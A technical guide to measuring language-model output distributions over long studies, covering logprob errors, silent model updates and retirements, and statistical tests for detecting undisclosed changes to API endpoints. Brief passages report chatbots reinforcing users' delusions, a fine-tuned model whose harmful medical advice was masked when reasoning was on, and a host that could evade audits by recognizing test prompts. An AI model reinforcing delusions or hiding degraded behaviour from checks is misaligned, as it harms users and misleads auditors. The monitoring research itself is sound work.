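| A text's score changes a lot when a longer text joins its batch | Padding tokens counted as text | Mask the padding |
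| Thousands of logprobs are minus infinity | Values taken after filtering | Use raw logits |
| Probabilities add up to 0.99 or 1.01 | Probabilities rounded to 16 bits | Apply the softmax in FP32 |
| Probabilities add up to much less than 1 | Part of the vocabulary is missing | Check the length of the vector |
| Two models from one family have vectors of different lengths | Unused entries at the end of the vocabulary | Remove them before comparing the models |
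| A divergence is negative | Rounded probabilities | Start from logits in 64-bit numbers |

A filtered and rescaled list of probabilities also adds up to 1, but you can detect the filtering by counting the entries above zero. The smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models use the same tokenizer but produce vectors of different lengths. The extra entries don't correspond to any token.

A wrong template can be hard to notice, because a post-trained model often gives a sensible answer even without one. But the probabilities will differ from those the model produces in normal use. The easiest check is to convert the finished prompt's token IDs back into text and read all of it, including the markers. A base model needs no template, and adding one is a mistake.

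Answers that the tokenizer can split in several ways cause a less obvious error. Suppose a prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model gives a probability of 0.55 to "Canberra" with a leading space and 0.04 to "Canberra" without one. It also gives 0.02 to "Can" with a leading space and then 0.5 to "berra", which adds 0.01. The model answers Canberra with a total probability of 0.60, but a script that looks up a single token reports 0.55. The gap can differ between answers, so it can change which of two answers looks more likely.

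A space at the end of the prompt makes this worse. In most tokenizers, the space before a word is part of the word's token. If the prompt ends with a space, the usual token for "Canberra" would add a second space, and the model has to continue from a sequence that was rare in its training text. The space should go at the start of the answer instead.

Sampling can catch errors that the table misses. If the script gives Canberra a total probability of 0.60, then about 60 of 100 answers sampled at a temperature of 1 with no filter should be Canberra, give or take 5. A count of 85 would mean the script is missing some forms of the answer or the scored prompt differs from the one used for sampling.

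## Planning for changes to the model during a long study

A company can change a deployed model at any time, so a study that queries one for months may measure two or three different models and report the difference between them as a finding. Researchers can't stop these changes, but they can usually catch them by using dated snapshots, keeping every raw output and asking a fixed set of questions throughout. Running old and new versions side by side also helps, as does testing an open-weight model on the researchers' own hardware as a control.

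Model updates are harder to account for when a study tests each condition at a different time. Suppose a researcher measures a model's token entropy on English questions in March and on Swahili questions in June, and finds that it is 0.3 nats higher in Swahili. If the company updated the model in May, the update could explain some or all of the gap, and the researcher couldn't tell from the data how much. Without adding any questions, the researcher can ask half of each language's questions in March and the other half in June, then compare the languages within each month.

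### Lost ability or changed habits

In the best-known study of a changing model, *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. They asked each one whether 1,000 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same months.

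The first version of the paper tested only 500 numbers, all of them prime, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disagreed in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). When they tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test made up only of primes, this change in behavior looks like a large loss of capability.

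Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and their revised results for GPT-4 fit this explanation well.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites only | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Programs that passed as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed after removal of non-code text | 52% | 70% |

A rule that checks only the last digit would produce the March score. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those composites end in an even digit or a 5. Calling numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the whole test. Calling every number composite would score 50%, close to the June result. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with any factor below 30, so the last digit didn't help in their test,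 and the March version's advantage disappeared.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used such a rule, and accuracy alone can't settle the dispute over how it reached its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the model usually listed the possible factors without dividing by any of them, but for the revised paper, Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers in full and judged the logic mostly sound.

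The model's behavior clearly did change. The average answer to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. In the programming test, the June version added formatting marks around its code, which made most of the programs fail. With the marks removed, 35 of its 50 programs worked, compared with 26 for the March version, though that difference could still be luck. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

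A change in how a model responds can undermine a study of output distributions, even if the model's ability stays the same. For example, if a model stops reasoning before it answers, the probabilities at the answer token come from a different context, so a researcher can't compare them with earlier ones.

Every long study should run each model version twice to measure how much its answers vary by chance, as Chen and colleagues did. They found that GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of the questions in an opinion survey between March and June. Two runs of the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%.

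### Five kinds of change

A deployed model can change when its host points its alias to a different version, updates the serving software, repairs a fault, changes the system prompt or retires the model. OpenAI has documented cases of all of these except a changed system prompt, and the clearest case of that comes from Anthropic.

The model behind an API alias can change during a study. OpenAI introduced the alias `chat-latest` on 5 May 2026 for the model ChatGPT was using at the time, and announced new versions on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A study that used this alias from the start of June to the end of October would have measured four models.

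The form of a model name doesn't show whether the provider can point it to a different model. `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` contains a version number, but OpenAI pointed it to a newer model on 10 February 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that made its tone more measured and put important information first more reliably, which would change the probabilities starting with the opening words of an answer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recent model names contain no date but refer to fixed snapshots. It also counts ten documented releases in 19 months under the name `deepseek-chat`.

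*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) shows how much behavior can change under the same model name. Kirgis and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. An earlier benchmark had used the same 14 opening prompts with `gpt-5-chat-latest` in August 2025 and found about ten times as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behavior, such as pushing back. In October, Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model name and found roughly the opposite ratio. A paper based on either month alone would have been wrong about the other. Results for `chatgpt-4o-latest` were about the same in both months, so a difference in testing procedure probably doesn't explain the change.

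Researchers can also mistake a documented change for an undisclosed one. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on the same materials-science task and found that error changed sharply on 20 November 2024. It attributes the change to an undocumented update, but OpenAI's changelog lists a new GPT-4o snapshot on that date.

**The serving software changes.** On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the "model and model weights are unchanged", but it did not report whether the outputs had changed. Faster software can shift the logprobs slightly even when the weights stay the same. This probably wouldn't affect a study of accuracy, but it might affect one that looks for small differences in logprobs.

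**The host fixes a bug without changing the model's name.** On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. It advised users who send images to rerun their evaluations. On 13 March, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, it had made a similar fix to that model and told users they didn't need to do anything, although some image results might improve. An unexpected improvement can distort a long study's results as easily as a decline. Waiting a few weeks after a launch before starting a study may avoid some of these early changes.

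**The system prompt changes.** A system prompt is the set of instructions a company or developer places before the user's text. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the line limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail, and later tests found a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, after three Claude models had behaved differently for four days even though their weights had not changed.

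Anthropic's incident report also covers a fault that users learned about only after the company had fixed it. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes the main details. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it would clear the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April but did not explain it publicly until 23 April.

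Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March. At first it had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. An outside researcher with fewer tests could easily have missed the problems too. The faults were in Claude Code rather than the models, so they mainly concern studies that used that tool.

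**The host retires the model.** This is the easiest change to notice because requests start to fail. It is also the hardest to recover from because nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements.

### Retirement dates and notice periods

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions in the API on 14 January 2027, which leaves researchers who rely on these models' logprobs little time to use them. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes the logprobs from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as reliable, while newer OpenAI models return them only under restrictions or not at all.

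| Models | Announcement | Shutdown | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. The minimum is three months for specialized variants, such as chat and Codex models, and can be as little as two weeks for previews. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got less than six months, although they don't resemble OpenAI's examples of specialized variants, and its list of retirements gives no reason. A study plan therefore shouldn't depend on six months' notice.

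OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, but a researcher should confirm before GPT-4o is shut down that GPT-6 Luna returns logprobs. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date.

A model can have different retirement dates on different services. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with 15 days' notice but kept them in the API (OpenAI, 2026). Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. The extra 143 days could give a researcher time to finish a study, but the two hosts may use different settings or filters, so the researcher should compare them while both are available.

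Other companies also retire models quickly. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. According to trackers it cites, a model typically lasts 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. A project that takes a year from first measurement to publication may therefore outlast its model.

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 papers used at least one model that its company had retired or scheduled for retirement, and 34.3% used at least one that had already been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot, so readers often can't tell which version produced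 a result.

Providers can withdraw models soon after a study measures them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) rechecked the eight model variants in its main results and found that the provider had withdrawn four of them about a month after the measurements.

### Protecting the study

Researchers should use dated snapshots to avoid the most common problem, an alias that starts pointing to a different model. They should check the company's documentation to confirm that the snapshot's name is fixed, and record the model name returned with each response. All nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offered versioned names, but only five documented how to select a fixed snapshot, and only two published a list showing where each alias pointed.

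Researchers who use a snapshot still have to trust the company not to change it. In June 2025, OpenAI's Ted Sanders wrote that the company never silently changes the models in its API, with the explicit exception of `chatgpt-4o-latest` (quoted in Willison, 2025). Abraham and Bucknall found no company that lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. A company can also announce a change but keep the same name, as OpenAI did with its image repairs.

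**Store the raw output and every setting.** For each request, the researcher should save:

- the full prompt, including any system prompt;
- the host, the requested and returned model names, and the time;
- the temperature, reasoning effort, output format and time limit;
- the complete response, with any logprobs and error messages.

Logprobs need special care because a company may stop returning them before it retires the model. Error messages also matter, because a failed request doesn't always mean that a model is inaccessible. An earlier version of *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. The revised study withdrew that finding because the evidence couldn't distinguish a fault in the models from a timeout or a software error, and models that reason for a long time could have missed the deadline.

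**Anchor questions** are a fixed set of questions that the researcher asks in every session with the same settings. They should resemble the study's questions and include some that the model gets right only part of the time, because a model can change a good deal before it fails an easy question. The researcher should keep them private so that they don't end up in a later model's training data.

The researcher should run the anchors twice on the first day to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this comparison of a model with itself a null test. Later differences mean little unless they are larger than this variation.

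Average scores can hide changes in a model's answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research in which updates improved overall performance but made some individual answers worse. In a preliminary test of seven traits, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of them while the overall score stayed the same. Researchers should therefore compare anchor results question by question and by type.

Reasoning can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The model's answers looked normal with reasoning on, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, but got steadily worse with reasoning off as the harmful share increased. If the API allows it, a few anchors should run without reasoning, even in a study of a reasoning model.

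When a company announces a replacement model, the researcher should give both versions the same questions in the same weeks, so that any difference between their results can't come from the season, the questions or the marking. OpenAI gives its customers similar advice. A single correction is usually not enough to join the two halves of a study, because the new version may score higher on one type of question and lower on another, so it is safer to report each version's results separately.

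A study can overlap the old and new versions only if the old one remains available. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI pointed the names of several audio models to newer snapshots and listed dated names for the previous snapshots. It gives no such names in its `chat-latest` announcements, so a study that uses that alias may have no old version to return to.

A self-hosted open-weight model can serve as a control. The researcher runs it from saved files at every session, with the same questions, prompts and marking as the closed model. Because the files stay the same, any change in its results must come from the researcher's procedure. A small model is enough if it gets a reasonable share of the questions right.

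Researchers without a suitable GPU can use a host that identifies exact versions. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Replicate gives each deployment a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available.

### An example with 500 questions

Suppose a researcher asks a closed model the same 500 questions in March and September through a model alias, and another model grades the answers. The closed model gets 310 right in March (62%) and 330 in September (66%), and the researcher wants to know whether it has improved.

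The next step is to count the questions on which the result changed. Say that 85 answers went from wrong to right and 65 went from right to wrong. With $b = 85$, $c = 65$ and $n = 500$, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{150 - 0.8}}{500} \approx 0.024.$$

The increase is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 8.8. That interval includes zero, so sampling error could explain the whole increase.

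The same totals would have been much stronger evidence if 30 answers had improved and only 10 had got worse. The standard error would then have been 1.3 points, and the interval about 1.5 to 6.5. A researcher who saved only the two percentages couldn't tell these cases apart.

Researchers should also report how small a change their study could have detected. With as many changed answers as in the first case, a test of 500 questions would detect a true change of about 7 points 80% of the time. Detecting a 4-point change equally often would take about 1,500 questions.

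As a control, the researcher ran an open-weight model on the same questions in both months, with the same software and batches, so its answers should be identical.

| Control in September | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers, same score | The prompts and marking probably stayed the same | Treat the 4 points as chance or a change in the closed model |
| Same answers, higher score | The marking became more lenient | Mark both months' answers again with one fixed marker |
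| Different answers | The prompts, software or hardware changed | Find and reverse the change before comparing months |

Suppose the control's answers are identical but its score rises from 275 to 293, or 3.6 points. The open-weight model can't have improved, so the marking must have changed, perhaps because the marking model's name was also an alias. The researcher uses the September marker to re-mark the closed model's stored March answers, and 327 now count as right instead of 310. The remaining increase, from 327 to 330, is 0.6 points, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the marking.

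If the control's score had stayed at 275, the researcher could have ruled out a general change in marking, but the 4 points would still be within sampling error. A control removes other explanations, but the researcher needs more questions to make the closed model's result more precise. If the March snapshot is still available under a dated name, the researcher could ask both versions another 1,000 questions in the same week, bringing the total to the 1,500 needed. Anchors that return logprobs can reveal much smaller changes with far fewer requests, using the statistical tests in the next section.

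## Testing an endpoint for undisclosed changes

If an endpoint returns logprobs, one short request an hour is enough to detect many undisclosed changes, and it costs about 14 cents a year. If it returns only text, detection takes more requests, and the change usually has to be larger. Neither kind of test shows why the output changed, so an alarm is a reason to split the data at that point and investigate, not proof that the host replaced the model.

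### Logprob tracking

The cheapest method is logprob tracking, from Chauvin and colleagues. It compares the logprobs of a single output token in two periods.

1. Send the letter "x" and request one token of output with its top-k logprobs.
2. Repeat the request several times in each period.
3. List every token that appears in any response. Where a response lacks one of these tokens, fill in the lowest logprob in that response, since the true value can't be higher.
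4. Average each token's logprob within each period.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all $m$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

6. Shuffle the responses between the two periods many times and recalculate $S$ each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which $S$ is at least as large as the real one.

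Here is an invented example with k = 2 and three responses per period. An asterisk marks a filled-in value.

| Response | "It" | "Hi" | "You" |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −1.20* |
| March 2 | −0.54 | −1.16 | −1.16* |
| March 3 | −0.52 | −1.18 | −1.18* |
| April 1 | −0.80 | −1.30 | −1.30* |
| April 2 | −0.84 | −1.34* | −1.34 |
| April 3 | −0.82 | −1.32 | −1.32* |
| Difference between averages | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

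The average difference, $S$, is 0.19. There are 20 ways to divide six responses into two groups of three. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value this large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three responses per period, the p-value can never be lower than this, however much the endpoint has changed. With ten per period, there are 184,756 divisions, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.00001.

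The filled-in values are conservative. In the first March response, "It" and "Hi" together have 91% of the probability, so the logprob of "You" can't be above −2.4. The method uses −1.20, which makes March look more like April than it was.

The shuffling assumes that, if nothing changed, any response could equally well have come from either period. Requests sent in a single burst can break that assumption, so they should be spread over a day or more. A null test on two early periods shows how large $S$ gets when there is no known change.

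### How well it detects known changes

To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark. It consists of 58 altered versions of a model, made by fine-tuning it on between 1 and 512 examples, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to its weights. They applied the benchmark to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared three tests, each with ten samples per prompt and period. The AUC is the chance that a comparison with an altered model gives a higher score than a comparison of the original with itself.

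| Test | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking, one prompt | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparison of generated text, 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices with one response per prompt each hour, so collecting a new sample of ten responses per prompt takes ten hours.

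The intervals for logprob tracking and the question test overlap, so the overall AUCs are weak evidence that logprob tracking is more accurate. Logprob tracking has clearer advantages in price and sensitivity to small changes. Its AUC was still at least 0.9 when the altered model had lost only one weight in 1,024. The question test did as well only when the model had lost one weight in 16, and the text comparison only when it had lost half. The choice of prompt hardly mattered, since the longest one tested, at 33 tokens, did only about one percentage point better than "x".

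All three tests had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

TinyChange doesn't include quantization, the change that users of cheap hosts have most reason to suspect. The simulated server traffic also came from one controlled setup, whereas a commercial host may spread requests over several kinds of hardware. The AUC may therefore be lower than 0.915 on a commercial endpoint.

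### What 189 endpoints showed

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models run by third-party hosts, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers concluded that undisclosed changes are common even when a model's weights are public.

Open-weight models also made up most of the sample, so the count of 34 has to be compared with how long each group was monitored. The table groups the published figures by host. Treating Azure's four endpoints as closed models reproduces the reported split of 34 to 3. An endpoint-year is one endpoint monitored for a year.

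| Endpoints | Number | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on seven hosts | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.9 |

Open-weight endpoints account for 74% of the monitoring time. If all endpoints changed equally often, about 27 of the 37 changes would have been on open-weight models. Instead, 34 were, and the rate of change was about four times that of the closed models (1.1 against 0.27). If the changes were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 200 times. They weren't fully independent, because one update by a host can affect several of its endpoints, and two of the 37 changes showed up on both the free and the paid version of the same model.

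The difference is therefore probably real, but it may be due more to the hosts than to open weights. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint-year and Hyperbolic had none, although both served open-weight models. Azure's rate was as high as the open-weight group's, though it is based on only two changes.

OpenAI's endpoints triggered no alarms in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is fairly strong evidence of stability. At the average rate for all hosts, they would have had about six changes. The 95% upper limit on OpenAI's rate is about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, counting only changes large enough to trigger the alarm.

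Chauvin and colleagues deliberately made the alarm strict. Hourly checks over 42.8 endpoint-years come to about 375,000 comparisons, so a p-value threshold of 0.05 would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms. They instead compared each set of 24 responses with the next and flagged a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and exceeded its recent average on that endpoint by at least 12 standard deviations. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The invented example above, with an $S$ of 0.19, would not have triggered the alarm.

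The field study was therefore much less sensitive than the benchmark, and the true number of changes could be much higher than 37. The second condition also makes changes harder to detect on endpoints whose logprobs normally vary a lot, so these endpoints can appear stable even when they have changed.

Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the hosts in June and July 2025, but no host confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some of the changes may have been trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means the host had edited the tokenizer.

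### Tests that need only text

Model Equality Testing, from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compares generated text. It is the third test in the benchmark table. The researcher samples completions of the same prompts from two sources, which can be an endpoint and a trusted copy of the model, or one endpoint at two dates. The test then counts how often two completions have the same token or character at the same position. If $k$ is the average share of matching positions, the distance between sources $P$ and $Q$ is

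$$\text{MMD} = k_{PP} + k_{QQ} - 2k_{PQ}.$$

Suppose two completions from the same source match at 12% of positions on average, and completions from different sources match at 8%. The distance is then 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.08. Shuffling the completions between the sources gives a p-value, as in logprob tracking.

With 25 prompts and ten completions per prompt, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions. The AUC of 0.670 on TinyChange is consistent with this, because many of the benchmark's changes are far smaller than quantization to 4 or 8 bits.

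Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper approach. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If an update raises the logit of one of the tied tokens by $\delta$, that token's probability relative to the other becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

For a $\delta$ of 0.05, the probability rises from 0.50 to only 0.51 at a temperature of 1, but to 0.99 at a temperature of 0.01. At the lower temperature, a change too small to notice in ordinary sampling therefore turns an even split into nearly the same answer every time. If one token is already well ahead, a low temperature hides the change instead, because the model almost always picks that token both before and after the update.

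Rounding creates many exact ties between tokens, and the normal variation between requests then determines which token the endpoint returns. To find border inputs, the researcher sends many one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the endpoints tested. The researcher then samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, and later checks take only three samples of each.

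Three samples give little information about one input. If the two possible answers are equally likely, all three samples will agree a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is about one in 1,000, which is why the method averages over them.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to a temperature of 0, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. A search for border inputs found at least one on only 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how thorough it was. Two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock hid the model's reasoning, so its first token wasn't visible.

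The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One had a public explanation. According to its changelog, the host Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model on 29 January 2026. This confirmation is stronger than any for the 37 earlier changes. An alarm can therefore point to a change that the host announced but the researcher missed.

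Neither method suits a model that hides its reasoning and doesn't accept a custom temperature. A third option is to repeatedly ask the model to choose a letter, number or color from a short list, because models differ in which choices they favor. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used five such questions and 250 requests per audit, costing 0.3 to 4.8 cents. The study tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and usually detected when one was substituted for another. The test was designed to check resellers of model access, but a researcher can also use it to compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. It is unclear how well this would detect a small update to the same model.

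### Differences between hosts of the same open-weight model

Two endpoints with the same model name can differ as much as two different models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving four Llama models against Meta's published weights and found that 11 differed.

| Host | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 of 4 |
| Groq | 2 of 4 |
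| Fireworks | 1 of 4 |
| Replicate | 1 of 2 |
| Azure, DeepInfra, Together | 0 of 4 each |
| Anyscale | 0 of 1 |

At the 1% significance level, fewer than one of the 31 endpoints should have failed by chance, so chance can't explain the number of failures. Some of the differences were large. On one task, the outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Its completions also varied less than they should have, so a study of entropy on that endpoint would probably have underestimated it.

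A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed, so either these four weren't quantized or the test didn't detect it. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication.

A researcher can also check a host's output token by token against their own copy of an open-weight model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using 2,000 prompts at a temperature of 0, and measured how far each host's token fell below the local copy's first choice. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. At least two of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older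 chat template, which probably explains much of the gap. From the scores alone, a researcher might have concluded that both hosts were compressing the model.

Differences between hosts also affect accuracy. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120b and found a 9.5-point gap between the best and worst on AIME 2025, a maths competition. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on school maths problems varied by 16.6 points depending on the software used to run it.

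Some hosts are also much steadier than others. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled short answers from several hosts of Kimi K2 in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint set off an alarm. An endpoint like DeepInfra's may be sending requests to several different setups rather than having switched once from one to another. If so, the data can't be divided at a single date.

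Researchers who use a gateway such as OpenRouter should specify a single host in their requests. Otherwise, the gateway may switch between hosts and trigger an alarm even though no individual host has changed anything.

### Reading numerical precision from 20 logprobs

Logprobs can sometimes narrow down the cause of a change, because they contain traces of the number format in which the server stored the logits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single response with 20 logprobs is enough to distinguish the common formats.

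A logprob is its logit minus a shared constant, so two logprobs differ by the same amount as their logits. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125. For example, three logits in that range might give logprobs of −0.310, −1.810 and −2.685. The second and third are 1.5 and 2.375 below the first, which is exactly 12 and 19 steps of 0.125. Logits stored in the much finer FP32 format would almost never differ by exact multiples of 0.125 by chance.

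Real logits vary in size, and the spacing between the numbers a format can represent depends on their size. The full method therefore searches for a constant that turns all 20 logprobs back into numbers the format can represent. If it finds one for a coarse format, the logits were almost certainly in that format.

Zhang and colleagues found FP32 logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The use of BF16 may explain the complaint on OpenAI's forum that the company's logprobs looked rounded. It also limits what a single response from GPT-4.1 can show, because the true difference between two tokens' logits may be smaller than one BF16 step.

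If the format changes on the same day as an alarm, the host has probably changed its serving software or hardware, but it may also have replaced the model. An unchanged format rules out little, because the method identifies only the format of the logits, and a server can store the weights in 4 bits and still compute the logits in 32. A host could also defeat the method by adding a little random noise to the logprobs.

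### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that the output distribution changed for the prompts in the test. The cause could be new weights, a different system prompt, a software update or another type of GPU. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the host Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

Restarting a server can change the text that an unchanged model produces. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) describes a bug report of this in vLLM, which times different ways of adding up numbers when it starts and uses the fastest, which wasn't always the same one. Text-based tests can also produce false positives. Miao and colleagues found that small changes to the settings could make an unchanged model fail their test. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that this can lead to false accusations against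 honest hosts, and proposes testing which tools a model chooses to use, since small changes to the prompt rarely affect that choice.

The size of a detected change is also a poor guide to its effect on a study. Accuracy on medical questions might stay the same after a large shift in the reply to "x" and change after a small one.

The first step is to repeat the test with new requests and a second prompt, and to check that the researcher's script, account and gateway settings are the same as before. If the change is still there, the host's changelog may explain it, and the researcher can also ask the host.

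The researcher should then treat the data from before and after the change as coming from two different endpoints. Sending one request an hour and using 24 responses in each comparison usually dates the change to within about a day. Data from that day should go in neither group. Rerunning the anchor questions shows how much the change affected the study's main measure.

Suppose the average token entropy on the anchors was 1.42 nats before the alarm and 1.47 after it, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.09 for the difference. If the study's main finding is a gap of 0.30 nats between two languages, the change is too small to explain it, provided the anchors resemble the study's questions. If the finding is a gap of 0.04 nats and most of the data for one language came after the alarm, the change could explain all of it. The researcher would then have to compare the languages within each period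 or collect the data again.

Pooling the two periods is reasonable only if every value in the interval for the difference between them is too small to affect the conclusion. The lack of a significant difference on the anchors is not enough, because a small set of anchors can easily miss a real one.

An endpoint can also change without triggering an alarm. A test that reads only the first token would miss a change that affects only long answers, and could miss a fault that affects only some requests. Bugs in Anthropic's systems in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. A dishonest host could also recognize a test prompt such as a lone "x" and send it to the original model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* avoids recognizable prompts for this reason, but it needs a local copy of the model, so it works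 only for open-weight models.

### What is lost as logprobs disappear

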